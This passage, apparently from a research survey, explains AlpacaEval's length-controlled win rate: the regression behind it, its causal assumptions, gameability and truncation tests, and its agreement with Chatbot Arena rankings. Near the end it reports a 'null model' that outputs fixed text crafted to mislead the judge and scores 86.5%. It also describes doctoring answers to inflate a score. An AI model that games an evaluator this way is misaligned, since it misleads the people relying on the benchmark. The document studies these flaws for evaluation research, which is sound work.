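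This dilution can shrink a correlation, but probably not to the size the audit found. Suppose a fifth of natural pairs are close in quality, the judge's score on those is +0.40, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's on padded pairs, and length has no effect on the rest. The net preference over all pairs is then 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08. If the length differences are normally distributed, that gives a correlation of about 0.06, roughly six times the highest value Norman and colleagues report.

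Opposite effects may also cancel out. Long natural answers contain both useful detail and filler, so a judge that rewards the detail and penalises the filler could show almost no overall preference for length. This is more plausible than it would have been in 2023, because the 2026 judges penalise padding. But the two effects are very unlikely to cancel almost exactly in all 21 judges, so the doubts about how the audit calculated its correlations remain. GPT-4o's results don't conflict, at least with a minimal prompt, because it shows almost no preference in either test.

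### What else a rewrite changes

The main objection to all these experiments is that a model asked to lengthen a text also changes it in other ways. The new version may be more fluent or more tedious, sound more confident, or use more formatting, and the judge may be reacting to those changes rather than to the length.

Lukassen and colleagues give an example in which the task is to find the price of a pen. The clear answer works it out in three plain sentences. Its padded version adds "interestingly enough" and ends by saying that the result "can be firmly concluded". The less clear answer is full of slang, and its padded version has even more. The padding changed the tone of both answers as well as their length.

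Tone and formatting can matter more than length does. In another of their tests, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep the length the same. When the better answer was rewritten this way, the accuracy of a typical model that returns probabilities fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also biased the 2026 language-model judges. Soumik found a similar effect from formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for preferring answers with headings, lists and bold type over the same content in plain prose was +0.76, nearly twice its score for padding. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human readers chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

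Formatting is unlikely to explain all of Soumik's padding results. Claude Sonnet 4 (+0.68) favoured formatted answers almost as strongly as Gemini did but showed no preference for expanded ones. If the expansions had won mainly because of their formatting, Claude should have favoured them too, unless it penalised the filler enough to cancel the effect.

Experiments can avoid this objection by leaving the original wording alone. Zheng and colleagues kept the whole original list in the padded answer, but the list they added was still GPT-4's rewording. *BabelJudge* (2026), a benchmark for judges in several languages, avoids rewording altogether. It uses a fixed rule to append repeated sentences from the answer, which works the same way in every language. Soumik's truncation by sentence also follows a fixed rule. These edits are less realistic, though, because few assistants repeat their sentences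 word for word or stop 40% of the way through. A judge that detects such edits may still reward ordinary wordiness.

Lukassen and colleagues padded each answer in turn. This shows whether a judge rewards or penalises the padded text, wherever it appears, but not whether the judge is responding to the number of words or to their tone. They acknowledge that the rewrites may change more than the property they meant to change.

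A paraphrase of about the same length would be a more direct control. If a judge reacted as strongly to the paraphrase as to the padded version, the cause would be the rewriting, but if it reacted only to the padded version, the cause would be the extra text. Human verdicts on the same edited answers would then help to distinguish bias from reasonable preference. Hu and colleagues collected human verdicts on their concise and detailed answers, and these largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's. However, those answers differ in content as well as length.

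## How the length-controlled win rate is computed

The length-controlled (LC) win rate is calculated from verdicts the judge has already given, so it doesn't require editing answers and judging them again, as the experiments above do. Dubois and colleagues take the 805 verdicts AlpacaEval already has for a model, estimate how the judge's choice varies with length, and calculate the win rate without that variation. Users can therefore correct old results too, using a command given in AlpacaEval's documentation.

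The length-controlled win rate is a counterfactual estimate of what the win rate would be if the evaluated model's answers were the same length as the baseline's. Two free-text answers rarely have exactly the same length, so keeping only equal-length pairs would leave very few. The calculation instead uses all 805 pairs to fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict, with length as one of the inputs, and then computes the win rate for a length difference of zero.

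### The three terms

The simplest version of the regression is the Bradley–Terry formula that Chatbot Arena uses for its rankings. If θ_m and θ_b are the strengths of the evaluated model m and the baseline b, the probability that m wins is

logistic(θ_m − θ_b), where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The number t is the log-odds of a win. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, log-odds of 1 about 73%, and log-odds of −1 about 27%. Log-odds can take any value, so a formula can add several influences together and the logistic function will still convert the sum to a probability between 0 and 1.

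Dubois and colleagues add two more influences, length and the instruction:

q(m wins on x) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_{m,b} · tanh(d_x / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here x is an instruction, d_x is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's answer, and s is the standard deviation of these differences.

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the model's advantage over the baseline when the other two terms are zero. A negative value means the model would usually lose to the baseline if their answers were equally long.

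In the length term, dividing d_x by s expresses the length difference in standard deviations, so a value of 1 means that the model's answer was one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The formula doesn't subtract the average difference first, although standardising a variable often includes that step. If it did, setting the term to zero would describe answers with the model's usual length difference instead of answers of equal length.

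The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdict depends on that difference. The model does better where its answers are longer if φ is positive, and worse if φ is negative. The regression can therefore also fit a judge that penalises length, but it has to be refitted for each new judge.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises steeply near zero and flattens out towards 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones. It equals about 0.46 at half a standard deviation of extra length, 0.76 at one, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three. The first standard deviation therefore changes the log-odds by 0.76φ, and the third by only 0.03φ. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected strongly diminishing returns from length. It also caps the effect, so with φ = 0.8, extra length can multiply the odds of a win by at most e^0.8, or about 2.2.

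Tanh only flattens, so it can't represent a preference that rises and then falls, as Hu and colleagues found when GPT-4's answers became very long. Other curves were possible, since the properties described below require only a function that changes sign when its input does.

The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. Its first factor, γ_x, depends only on the instruction and is the same for every model. It is high when models tend to do better than usual against the baseline, which means the instruction is hard for the baseline. The second factor, ψ_m − ψ_b, measures how closely the evaluated model follows this common pattern. A value of 1 means the model gains and loses on the same instructions as other models, by the same amounts, while a value of 0 means its results are unrelated to the pattern.

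Dubois and colleagues include the instruction-difficulty term because it accounts for some of the variation between instructions, which makes the estimates of the model and length effects more precise. The term isn't needed to remove bias, since a model's identity doesn't affect how hard an instruction is for the baseline.

### Why 50% still means a tie

Dubois and colleagues designed the regression so that, as with the raw win rate, a model scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models gives 100% minus the original score.

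When a model is compared with itself, θ_b − θ_b and ψ_b − ψ_b are both zero. The length term is also zero because the answers are identical. (Strictly, s is then zero too and the ratio is undefined, but zero is the only sensible value.) The formula therefore gives logistic(0), which is 50%. The raw score is also 50%, because AlpacaEval counts two identical answers as half a win for each side.

Swapping the models reverses the signs of θ_m − θ_b, the instruction term and the length difference. The length term changes sign too, because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u) and φ and s are the same whichever model comes first. The whole sum t therefore becomes −t. Since logistic(−t) = 1 − logistic(t), the probability on every instruction becomes one minus its old value, and so does the average.

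Every model on the leaderboard has coefficients relative to the same baseline, so the difference between two models' coefficients predicts the win rate between them. If one model has a model term of −0.6 and another −1.4, then, ignoring the instruction term, the first should beat the second with probability logistic(−0.6 + 1.4) = logistic(0.8), or 69%. Dubois and colleagues use this to predict what the leaderboard would look like with any of its models as the baseline.

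This could be useful for comparing a tuned model with its base model, since the judge need not have evaluated their answers side by side. But the result is a prediction that relies on the judge being consistent across opponents. It will be wrong if the judge favors one model's style only against GPT-4 Turbo.

### Setting the length term to zero

Once the coefficients are known, equal length means d_x = 0 for every instruction. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears, leaving

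LC win rate (m, b) = 100 × average over x of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

In an invented example with three instructions, the model term is −0.6, the length coefficient is 0.8, and there is no instruction term. The model's answers are longer than the baseline's on two instructions and shorter on the third.

| Length difference (standard deviations) | Length term | Log-odds | Predicted chance of a win | Chance at equal length |
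|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +0.724 | +0.124 | 53.1% | 35.4% |
| +0.5 | +0.370 | −0.230 | 44.3% | 35.4% |
| −0.5 | −0.370 | −0.970 | 27.5% | 35.4% |
| Average | | | 41.6% | 35.4% |

With its actual lengths, the model has a predicted win rate of 41.6%. This corresponds to the raw win rate, because an ordinary logistic regression fits the coefficients so that the average prediction equals the average verdict, though regularisation, described below, can make the two differ slightly. At equal length the model's predicted win rate is 35.4%, so the estimated effect of length on the score is 6.2 points. The baseline's three predicted win rates at the actual lengths are 46.9%, 55.7% and 72.5%. They average 58.4%, which is 100 − 41.6, and the baseline's LC win rate is 64.6%.

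The correction can also raise a score. On the third instruction, the model wrote less than the baseline, so its chance of winning rises from 27.5% to 35.4%. A model that wrote less than the baseline on nearly every instruction would gain overall if its length coefficient was positive.

The example leaves out the instruction term, so the model has the same chance of winning on every instruction at equal length. Suppose instead that the three instructions have difficulties γ of +1, 0 and −1, and that the model follows the common pattern, so that ψ_m − ψ_b = 1. Its chances at equal length become 59.9%, 35.4% and 16.8%, which average 37.4%. The difficulties average zero, but the win rate still rises by two points because equal steps in log-odds aren't equal steps in probability. The formula therefore averages the probabilities over all the instructions instead of converting the model term directly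 into a percentage.

The correction can differ greatly between models whose answers have nearly the same average length. On the March 2024 leaderboard, GPT-4's answers averaged 1,365 characters and those of Guanaco-7B, a small open chat model, averaged 1,364, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. The correction raised GPT-4's win rate from 23.6% to 38.1% but left Guanaco-7B's at 2.9%.

Part of the reason is that a change in log-odds moves a score near zero by only a few points. That doesn't fully explain the result, because GPT-4's rise corresponds to roughly 0.7 in log-odds, and the same rise would have taken Guanaco's score to about 5.6%. The regression must have estimated only a weak relationship between the length of Guanaco's answers and its results, perhaps because the judge rejected nearly all of them, long or short. A correction based on average length alone would have treated the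 two models alike.

### How the coefficients are fitted

The regression learns from the judge's verdicts. In AlpacaEval 2.0 each verdict is a probability, so the fit tries to match a figure such as 0.8 and not just a win or a loss. It minimises the cross-entropy, which for a verdict y and a prediction q is

−[ y · log q + (1 − y) · log(1 − q) ]

For any y, this is smallest when q equals y, and it grows quickly when the regression is confident and wrong. (The loss that Dubois and colleagues print lacks the logarithm, although they name it as cross-entropy.)

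Repeating the fit from the published verdicts requires knowing which model a high score favours. AlpacaEval stores each preference as a number from 1 to 2, and numbers near 2 favour the evaluated model, so subtracting 1 gives the probability that the evaluated model wins. One line of the documentation assigns that probability to the baseline's answer instead, which contradicts the win-rate formula in the same paragraph.

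All models are compared with the same baseline, so its coefficients θ_b and ψ_b can be set to zero. That leaves three coefficients for each model and one difficulty for each instruction. With 128 models and 805 instructions, there are 3 × 128 + 805 = 1,189 unknowns and 128 × 805 = 103,040 verdicts, which is ample data for estimating them.

Dubois and colleagues nevertheless fit the coefficients in two stages. In the first, they estimate the difficulties γ_x from all the models together, holding ψ_m − ψ_b at 1 for every model, which temporarily assumes that each instruction is equally hard for every model. They keep only the difficulties from this stage.

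The second stage fits θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, using that model's 805 verdicts and keeping the difficulties fixed at their first-stage values. Adding a new model therefore can't change other models' scores. In a joint regression, each new model would slightly shift the shared difficulties and thus every LC win rate already published.

The drawback of this stability is that the difficulties reflect the models that were on the leaderboard in early 2024, when Dubois and colleagues estimated them. A later model might struggle with different instructions. Its ψ can strengthen, weaken or reverse the old pattern, but can't replace it with a new one. Dubois and colleagues accept that fresh estimates would be better, but don't think constant updates are worth the trouble. Because the difficulty term mainly makes the estimate more precise, outdated difficulties should usually make an LC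 win rate noisier rather than push it in one direction.

Regularisation and cross-validation guard against overfitting, where a formula fits chance patterns in the data. L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the square of each coefficient, so the fit uses large coefficients only if they improve the predictions enough. In five-fold cross-validation, the program divides the data into five parts (161 verdicts each, for one model), fits the regression to four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until it has tested on every part. The usual purpose is to choose the penalty strength that best predicts the unseen verdicts. With so many verdicts, neither precaution should change the result much, but Dubois and colleagues wanted a procedure that also works for small leaderboards.

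The regression also includes a weak penalty on the length coefficient φ alone, so that developers can't raise a model's score by cutting its bad answers short. With this penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model term first, and to length only where the model term doesn't explain them.

### Length as a step between model and verdict

Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, which in causal analysis is a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. The choice of model affects the answer's length, which in turn affects the judge's verdict. The choice of model also affects the verdict through everything else about the answer, such as accuracy, relevance and tone. They call the influence through length an indirect effect and the rest the direct effect.

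A confounder, unlike a mediator, influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If a benchmark gave easy instructions to one model and hard ones to another, difficulty would be a confounder and the comparison would be unfair. AlpacaEval avoids this by giving every model the same 805 instructions. Length comes after the choice of model, so it can't be a confounder of that kind, although Dubois and colleagues call length a confounder in several places.

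The raw win rate is a statistically valid estimate of the total effect, which is how often the judge would prefer the model's answers as they are. It is the better score for readers who want to know this, because the LC win rate measures something different.

The name for the quantity that the LC win rate estimates is the controlled direct effect. It is the change in the outcome when the cause changes while an intervention holds the mediator at a chosen value. Here the change is from the baseline to the evaluated model, and the chosen value is a length difference of zero:

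controlled direct effect = (m's win rate at equal length) − (b's win rate against itself at equal length)

The second part is always 50%, so the controlled direct effect is the LC win rate minus 50 points. In the invented example, it is 35.4 − 50 = −14.6 points, so replacing the baseline's answers with the model's, at the same length, would lower the win rate by 14.6 points.

The predicted win rate can change with the chosen length difference. If all the answers in the example were one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the same coefficients would predict a win rate of 50.2%. Zero is a natural choice because it treats the two sides alike, but it ties every comparison to the baseline's length. For two models that usually write 800 characters, the LC win rate estimates how they would do with answers as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. Dubois and colleagues list wanting to compare answers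 at equal length as one of their simplifying assumptions.

### When the causal reading holds

The regression estimates φ by comparing instructions on which a model wrote more, relative to the baseline, with instructions on which it wrote less. The data don't include the same answer at two lengths. Interpreting φ as the effect of length therefore assumes that the answers don't differ in other ways that affect the judge's preference, apart from the difficulty that the instruction term covers.

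This will often be false. A model may write full answers on subjects it handles well and vague two-line answers on others. Its long answers then win partly because they are better informed, but the regression has no term for that, so it attributes those wins to length and overestimates φ. The correction will then lower the win rate too much if the model usually writes more than the baseline, and raise it too much if the model usually writes less. A model that writes longer answers on subjects it handles badly would cause the opposite error. The instruction term γ_x is the same for all models, so it helps only with differences that most of them share.

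As defined earlier, φ measures a length preference, not length bias, because it includes the effect of any useful detail in the extra words as well as the effect of padding. This matters in practice because, as the previous section described, Hu and colleagues found that information, as they measured it, rose closely with length. Adding an accuracy or information score to the regression could in principle separate the effect of useful detail from that of padding. Dubois and colleagues suggest using extra terms in this way to handle other biases, such as a preference for lists. But this would require a trustworthy measure of information for every answer, and such measures often come from another model.

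Another requirement is positivity, which means that some of a model's answers must be longer than the baseline's and some shorter. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, a 2024 paper on preference tuning, notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The paper adds that one of its own experiments may have failed the condition, which would make the LC win rates there inaccurate.

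Suppose a model's answers are on average 1,000 characters shorter than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 250 in the difference. Most of the scaled differences then lie between −6 and −2, where tanh is practically −1, so the length term is about −φ on every instruction. If the baseline's θ is set to zero and the instruction term is left out, the regression can estimate only the combined value θ − φ.

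If the verdicts imply that this combined value is −1, many pairs of coefficients fit almost equally well. If θ = −1 and φ = 0, the model is weak and length is irrelevant, which gives an LC win rate of 26.9%. If θ = −0.2 and φ = 0.8, the model is nearly as good as the baseline and loses mostly because its answers are short, which gives 45.0%. Because the data can hardly distinguish these cases, the penalties on the coefficients largely determine the score. More verdicts of the same kind wouldn't do much to distinguish the cases.

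Estimation is easier in less extreme cases, such as when all of a model's answers are somewhat shorter than the baseline's but by varying amounts. The regression can then estimate how the model's results change with length over that range. It still has no observations at a length difference of zero, so it has to extend the tanh curve to that point, and the LC win rate is only as accurate as the assumed curve. Models with very brief answers are most at risk of error from this. Falcon-7B-Instruct, for example, averaged 478 characters on the March 2024 leaderboard, less than a quarter of the baseline's average. The average doesn't show how many of its answers were longer than the baseline's, but that count would be easy to publish beside the score.

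*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* proposes prompting such a model for longer or shorter answers until both kinds are present. This would fill the gap in the data, but asking for more detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, as it did in the editing experiments.

### Regression adjustment elsewhere

The statistical idea is older than language-model judges. AlpacaEval's documentation describes predicting the outcome at a fixed value of the mediator as a common way to estimate a controlled direct effect, and Dubois and colleagues credit Tyler VanderWeele's 2010 work on such effects. They adapted the regression for a leaderboard, so that scores can still be interpreted as win rates and don't change when a new model is added.

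Chatbot Arena later adopted a similar adjustment for human votes. *Disentangling Style and Substance in Chatbot Arena* adds terms for style, including length, to the logistic regression behind the site's rankings. Each model's strength is then estimated with style held constant, much as θ is in AlpacaEval.

The main difference is that Arena fits one coefficient for each style feature across all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient, φ, for each model. A shared coefficient is estimated from far more variation in length, so a model that always writes briefly causes less trouble, because votes on other models also provide evidence of length's effect. But sharing assumes that extra length helps every model equally. The contrast between GPT-4 and Guanaco-7B suggests that this isn't true of AlpacaEval's judge, since extra words probably do little for an answer that the judge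 would reject anyway. A separate φ allows for that difference, but the regression has only 805 verdicts from which to estimate it.

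## How well the length control works

Dubois and colleagues tested the length-controlled (LC) win rate by asking models for shorter and longer answers, damaging a set of answers to skew the regression, and comparing the corrected ranking with Chatbot Arena's. Nearly all of their results come from one judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and from models available by March 2024. Other researchers have since repeated the comparison with the Arena, with less favourable results.

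### Asking for shorter or longer answers

Gameability is how much a score changes when someone tells the model to be brief or detailed. Dubois and colleagues want it to be low because a developer can change a model's verbosity with one sentence, and people usually read a leaderboard as a ranking of models, not of models plus prompts. They ran six models on the AlpacaEval instructions with a standard prompt, with a request to be as concise as possible without omitting necessary information, and with the request "Answer with as much detail as possible."

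| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, LC | Standard, raw | Standard, LC | Verbose, raw | Verbose, LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
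| Alpaca-7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo is also the baseline, so its score with the standard prompt is 50% by construction. Its raw score changes by 41.4 points between the concise and verbose prompts, while its length-controlled (LC) score changes by 9.7. Mixtral's LC score barely changes between prompts.

The correction helps much less for the other four models. GPT-4 (0613), the June 2023 version, still ranges from 21.6% to 33.8%, a spread of 12.2 points, down from 13.8 before the correction. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca-7B, the range in points gets slightly wider, partly because the correction raises their scores and the same change in log-odds covers more points at 20% than at 10%. Measured in log-odds, the range shrinks by about 80% for GPT-4 Turbo, 40% for GPT-4 (0613) and Claude 2.1, and a third for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but still grows a little for Alpaca-7B.

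Dubois and colleagues summarise the table with a normalised standard deviation, which falls from 25% to 10%. Dividing each model's standard deviation by that model's mean and averaging over the six models gives about 29% and 13%, so they may have normalised differently. The spread more than halves in both calculations.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* describes the LC rankings as generally stable. The six models keep the same order with the standard and verbose prompts, but Mixtral moves from fourth place to second with the concise prompt. Asking for detail still raises the LC win rate of some models. Claude 2.1 rises from 25.3% to 30.3%, level with GPT-4 (0613) under the standard prompt.

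A perfect correction might not make these scores flat, because a model that tries to be brief may leave out something the user needed, and its score should then fall. Mixtral's flat scores could mean that the regression removed exactly the judge's bias, or that it also removed credit for useful detail. Low gameability shows that length is no longer an easy way to raise a score, which is useful on a public leaderboard, but it doesn't show that the corrected scores are accurate.

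### Cutting weak answers short

The truncation test exploits how the regression estimates the effect of length. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The truncated answers almost always lose, while the full-length ones do well. A regression without safeguards therefore estimates a very large effect of length, and predicts a high win rate if all the answers had been as long as the baseline's.

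The doctored answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%. The LC win rate was 25.9% without the penalty on the length coefficient and 12.2% with it. The penalty removes a little over 60% of the undeserved gain and leaves 8.5 points. Dubois and colleagues report that the penalty has no perceptible effect on models whose answers haven't been doctored.

Truncating GPT-4's answers wouldn't be a worthwhile way to cheat, because the intact answers have a higher LC win rate, between 30.2% and 38.1% depending on the version. The result is more worrying for models that might produce the same pattern without any attempt to cheat, by writing full answers only on subjects they handle well. The penalty would only partly correct their scores.

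### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

A score can be hard to manipulate and still rank models badly, so Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with the Arena's. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Over 38 models, the correlation was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the LC win rate. By the formula, these correspond to a typical (root-mean-square) disagreement of about 3.8 places for the raw win rate and 2.2 for the LC win rate.

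A bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, was used to check how much this gain depended on the particular models. The p-value was 0.07, above the conventional 0.05 threshold. The same test against MT-Bench, which covered 34 of the Arena's models, gave 0.06. The improvement is therefore likely but not firmly established. The raw ranking already agreed closely with the Arena.

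LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the Arena, compared the benchmarks that April on 20 top models. The LC win rate had a correlation of 0.908, about the same as MT-Bench's 0.913, while LMSYS's new benchmark, Arena-Hard, reached 0.941. Most of the drop from 0.98 is probably because top models are close in quality and therefore harder to rank. AlpacaEval was clearly more precise than MT-Bench, distinguishing 83.2% of the model pairs with 95% confidence, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench.

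A recheck on newer models gave worse results. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared several benchmarks with the Arena's ranking of 18 April 2025. The comparison covered 23 models, ranging from Tulu 2, a tuned version of Llama 2, to Gemini 2.0 Flash. It used both the ordinary Arena ranking and one that adjusts the votes for style, including length.

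| Benchmark | Correlation with ordinary Arena ranking | Correlation with style-controlled ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.839 | 0.761 |
| AlpacaEval, LC | 0.815 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | 0.936 | 0.905 |
| IFEval | 0.893 | 0.919 |

IFEval uses programs to check whether an answer followed precise instructions, for example about its format. It predicted the Arena rankings better than AlpacaEval did, even though it doesn't use a judge model to rate open-ended quality.

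In this set, the LC win rate agrees with people no better than the raw win rate does. With 23 models, the differences between the two are too small to be very informative, but the gain seen in 2024 has disappeared. The typical disagreement with the style-controlled ranking is 4.7 places out of 23, compared with 2.2 out of 38 in the original test.

The correction improves the ranking of some models and worsens that of others. Arena voters rank Claude 3.5 Haiku well above Llama 3 70B. Haiku has the lower raw win rate (27.7% against 36.0%) but the higher LC win rate (46.4% against 38.1%), so the correction brings the order into agreement with the voters. Voters also rank Llama 3.1 405B far above the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. The 405B model has the higher raw win rate (33.6% against 29.1%) but the lower LC win rate (39.2% against 44.9%), so in this case the correction reverses the voters' order.

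Liu and colleagues suspect that stronger models are harder to rank, and every benchmark they tested had a lower correlation than its makers had reported. But Arena-Hard did much better on the same 23 models, so AlpacaEval's mostly simple instructions may be part of the problem. The ageing baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, is a less convincing explanation. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) finds that agreement with human rankings is best when the baseline is of middling strength. GPT-4 Turbo topped the leaderboard in early 2024 and has since moved towards the middle, so agreement should have improved.

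One result in the recheck does favour the correction. When Liu and colleagues averaged each benchmark's ranking with IFEval's, the LC version scored 0.925 against the style-controlled ranking and the raw version scored 0.891. The LC win rate may therefore contain information that IFEval lacks, although adding it raises IFEval's own score by only 0.006. Against the ordinary ranking, adding it raises IFEval's score more, from 0.893 to 0.950.

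### If voters like length too

Agreement with the Arena is a good test of the correction only if Arena voters are not themselves biased toward longer answers. In the comparisons described earlier, people often preferred the longer answer about as strongly as the judge did. If Arena voters do the same, a biased judge could still agree closely with them. Dubois and colleagues accept that the Arena has such biases, since internet users may notice surface features more readily than factual errors.

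If voters and the judge rewarded length equally, removing only the judge's preference should have made their rankings less alike. In 2024 the rankings became more alike, which suggests that the judge's preference was stronger than the voters' or favoured different models. This inference is only as reliable as the 0.07 result behind it, and the 2025 figures don't support it. It also doesn't show how much bias remains after the correction.

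The style-controlled ranking is a fairer standard because it adjusts the human votes for style too. If the LC win rate had removed most of the judge's style preferences, we would expect it to match this ranking at least as well as it matches the ordinary one. Its correlation with the style-controlled ranking is lower, at 0.746, compared with 0.815 for the ordinary ranking. The judge may still favor other features that voters like, such as headings and lists, which AlpacaEval's regression doesn't include. With so few models, chance could also explain a difference of this size.

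### Useful length

The regression removes the effect of everything correlated with length, including detail that readers want. The loss of that detail may matter a lot. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers have a raw win rate of 22.9% against its normal answers but an LC win rate of 41.9%, so the corrected measure puts them nearly level. When Hu and colleagues asked people to compare GPT-4's concise answers with its normal ones, people chose the concise ones only 10.8% of the time. The two experiments used different GPT-4 versions and prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the people clearly valued the missing text.

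When a leaderboard shows the raw win rate beside the length-controlled (LC) one, readers can still see how the answers compare as written. Using the LC win rate alone to measure what training achieved is harder to defend, because useful extra detail may be part of the achievement. Whether extra detail is useful depends on the request, and a single length coefficient for 805 different instructions can't account for that.

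### When nearly every answer is longer

The estimate also needs answers both shorter and longer than the baseline's, which is the positivity condition described in the previous section. A training experiment in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* may be an example of this condition failing. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. The model's LC win rate rose by 6.99 points, and its answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters, an increase almost as long as a whole baseline answer (2,049 characters).

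They doubted the gain because the same model had improved much less on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. Its best checkpoint gained 2.45 points on the June 2024 version. Another of their models, trained on GPT-4 Turbo's light revisions of Llama's own answers, gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard but only 5.08 in LC win rate, and its answers grew by 520 characters.

A failure of positivity could produce an error in this direction. When the data can't show whether quality or length caused a model's wins, the penalty on the length coefficient makes the fit attribute more of them to quality, so a wordy model's length-controlled win rate may still be inflated by its length.

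D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say only that positivity may have failed, and their figures allow other explanations. The 1,883-character difference is relative to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, not to AlpacaEval's baseline. It is also an average, so it could reflect a few enormous answers among many ordinary ones. Extreme length did not consistently raise the LC win rate. One fine-tuning run that added 12,669 characters lowered it by 22.29 points, and another that added 6,108 left it almost unchanged. The two benchmarks may also disagree because they test different things. Fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's answers could well improve open-ended writing more than factual knowledge.

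Checking the result on answers of similar length would settle many such cases. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), an audit of how much judges' verdicts vary, recalculates AlpacaEval comparisons using only the instructions where the model's answer is within 25% of the baseline's length. It then compares the results with a separate regression evaluated at equal length. The subset needs no extrapolation. If both methods favour the same model, the assumed curve matters little, and if almost no pairs qualify, the LC figure rests mostly on extrapolation. The subset estimate can be imprecise, since with 100 qualifying pairs a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to about 5 points. The qualifying instructions may also not be typical. The same problem is more severe for base models, which a later section covers.

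### Biases that remain

Setting the length difference to zero does not remove the judge's other preferences. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, its judges may favour style over factual accuracy. The developers also warn that LC win rates may favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs (noted in Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*). This matters for measuring the benefit of instruction tuning. Many instruction datasets consist of answers from GPT models, so a tuned model could beat its base model partly by sounding like the judge.

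Data from Nguyen and colleagues can be used to test this, though that wasn't their purpose. They fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on nine instruction datasets and had both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus judge the results. Two of the datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and Open Orca, contain answers written by GPT-4. The models trained on these two ranked third and fourth by LC win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but seventh and eighth with Claude. Switching to Claude raised the other seven models' scores by an average of 2.0 points and slightly lowered the scores of these two.

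Their raw win rates shift similarly, so the shift probably comes from the judge rather than the length correction. The shift is small, and each LC win rate is probably uncertain by about a point because the number of instructions is limited. Still, the shift is in the direction the developers warned about.

In a broader comparison, Dubois and colleagues used three judges to score five models. GPT-4 (0613) had an LC win rate of 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge but 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus. Mistral Large scored 45.5% when it judged its own answers, compared with 32.7% from GPT-4 Turbo and 28.2% from Claude. But it also gave other models high scores, and all three judges put the five models in the same order. Claude even scored GPT-4 Turbo above itself. Self-preference may therefore distort the gaps between models without often changing their order, at least when the models differ as much as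 these.

Small gaps are more common in research on training methods, where the same model may both rate the training answers and judge the finished models. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o for both. The LC win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. When a larger Llama model rated the training answers instead, 62% of that gain remained. In the same experiment with Mistral models, 82% remained. The rest of the gain could reflect a bias in GPT-4o's judgments toward models trained on its own ratings, or GPT-4o may just be the better rater. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact shares are uncertain.

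Developers can also still manipulate the judge in ways that the length correction doesn't block. Tsai and colleagues cite Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues (2025), who built a "null model" that ignores the question and always returns the same text, crafted to mislead the judge. It reached an LC win rate of 86.5%.

### AlpacaEval in 2026

The public leaderboard hasn't changed since December 2024 and, as Klu notes, lists no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, showed no change to the code between 27 December 2024 and March 2025. The maintainers have since made small updates. In August 2025 they added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge, but its scores aren't comparable with the published ones. Klu considers Arena-Hard and the Arena itself better maintained.

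Researchers still use the LC win rate, mainly to compare preference-tuning methods. *SP^2DPO* (2026) and *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which both propose variants of DPO, report it beside the raw win rate, as does *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026). This is reasonable, since preference tuning often makes answers longer, which would raise the raw win rate.

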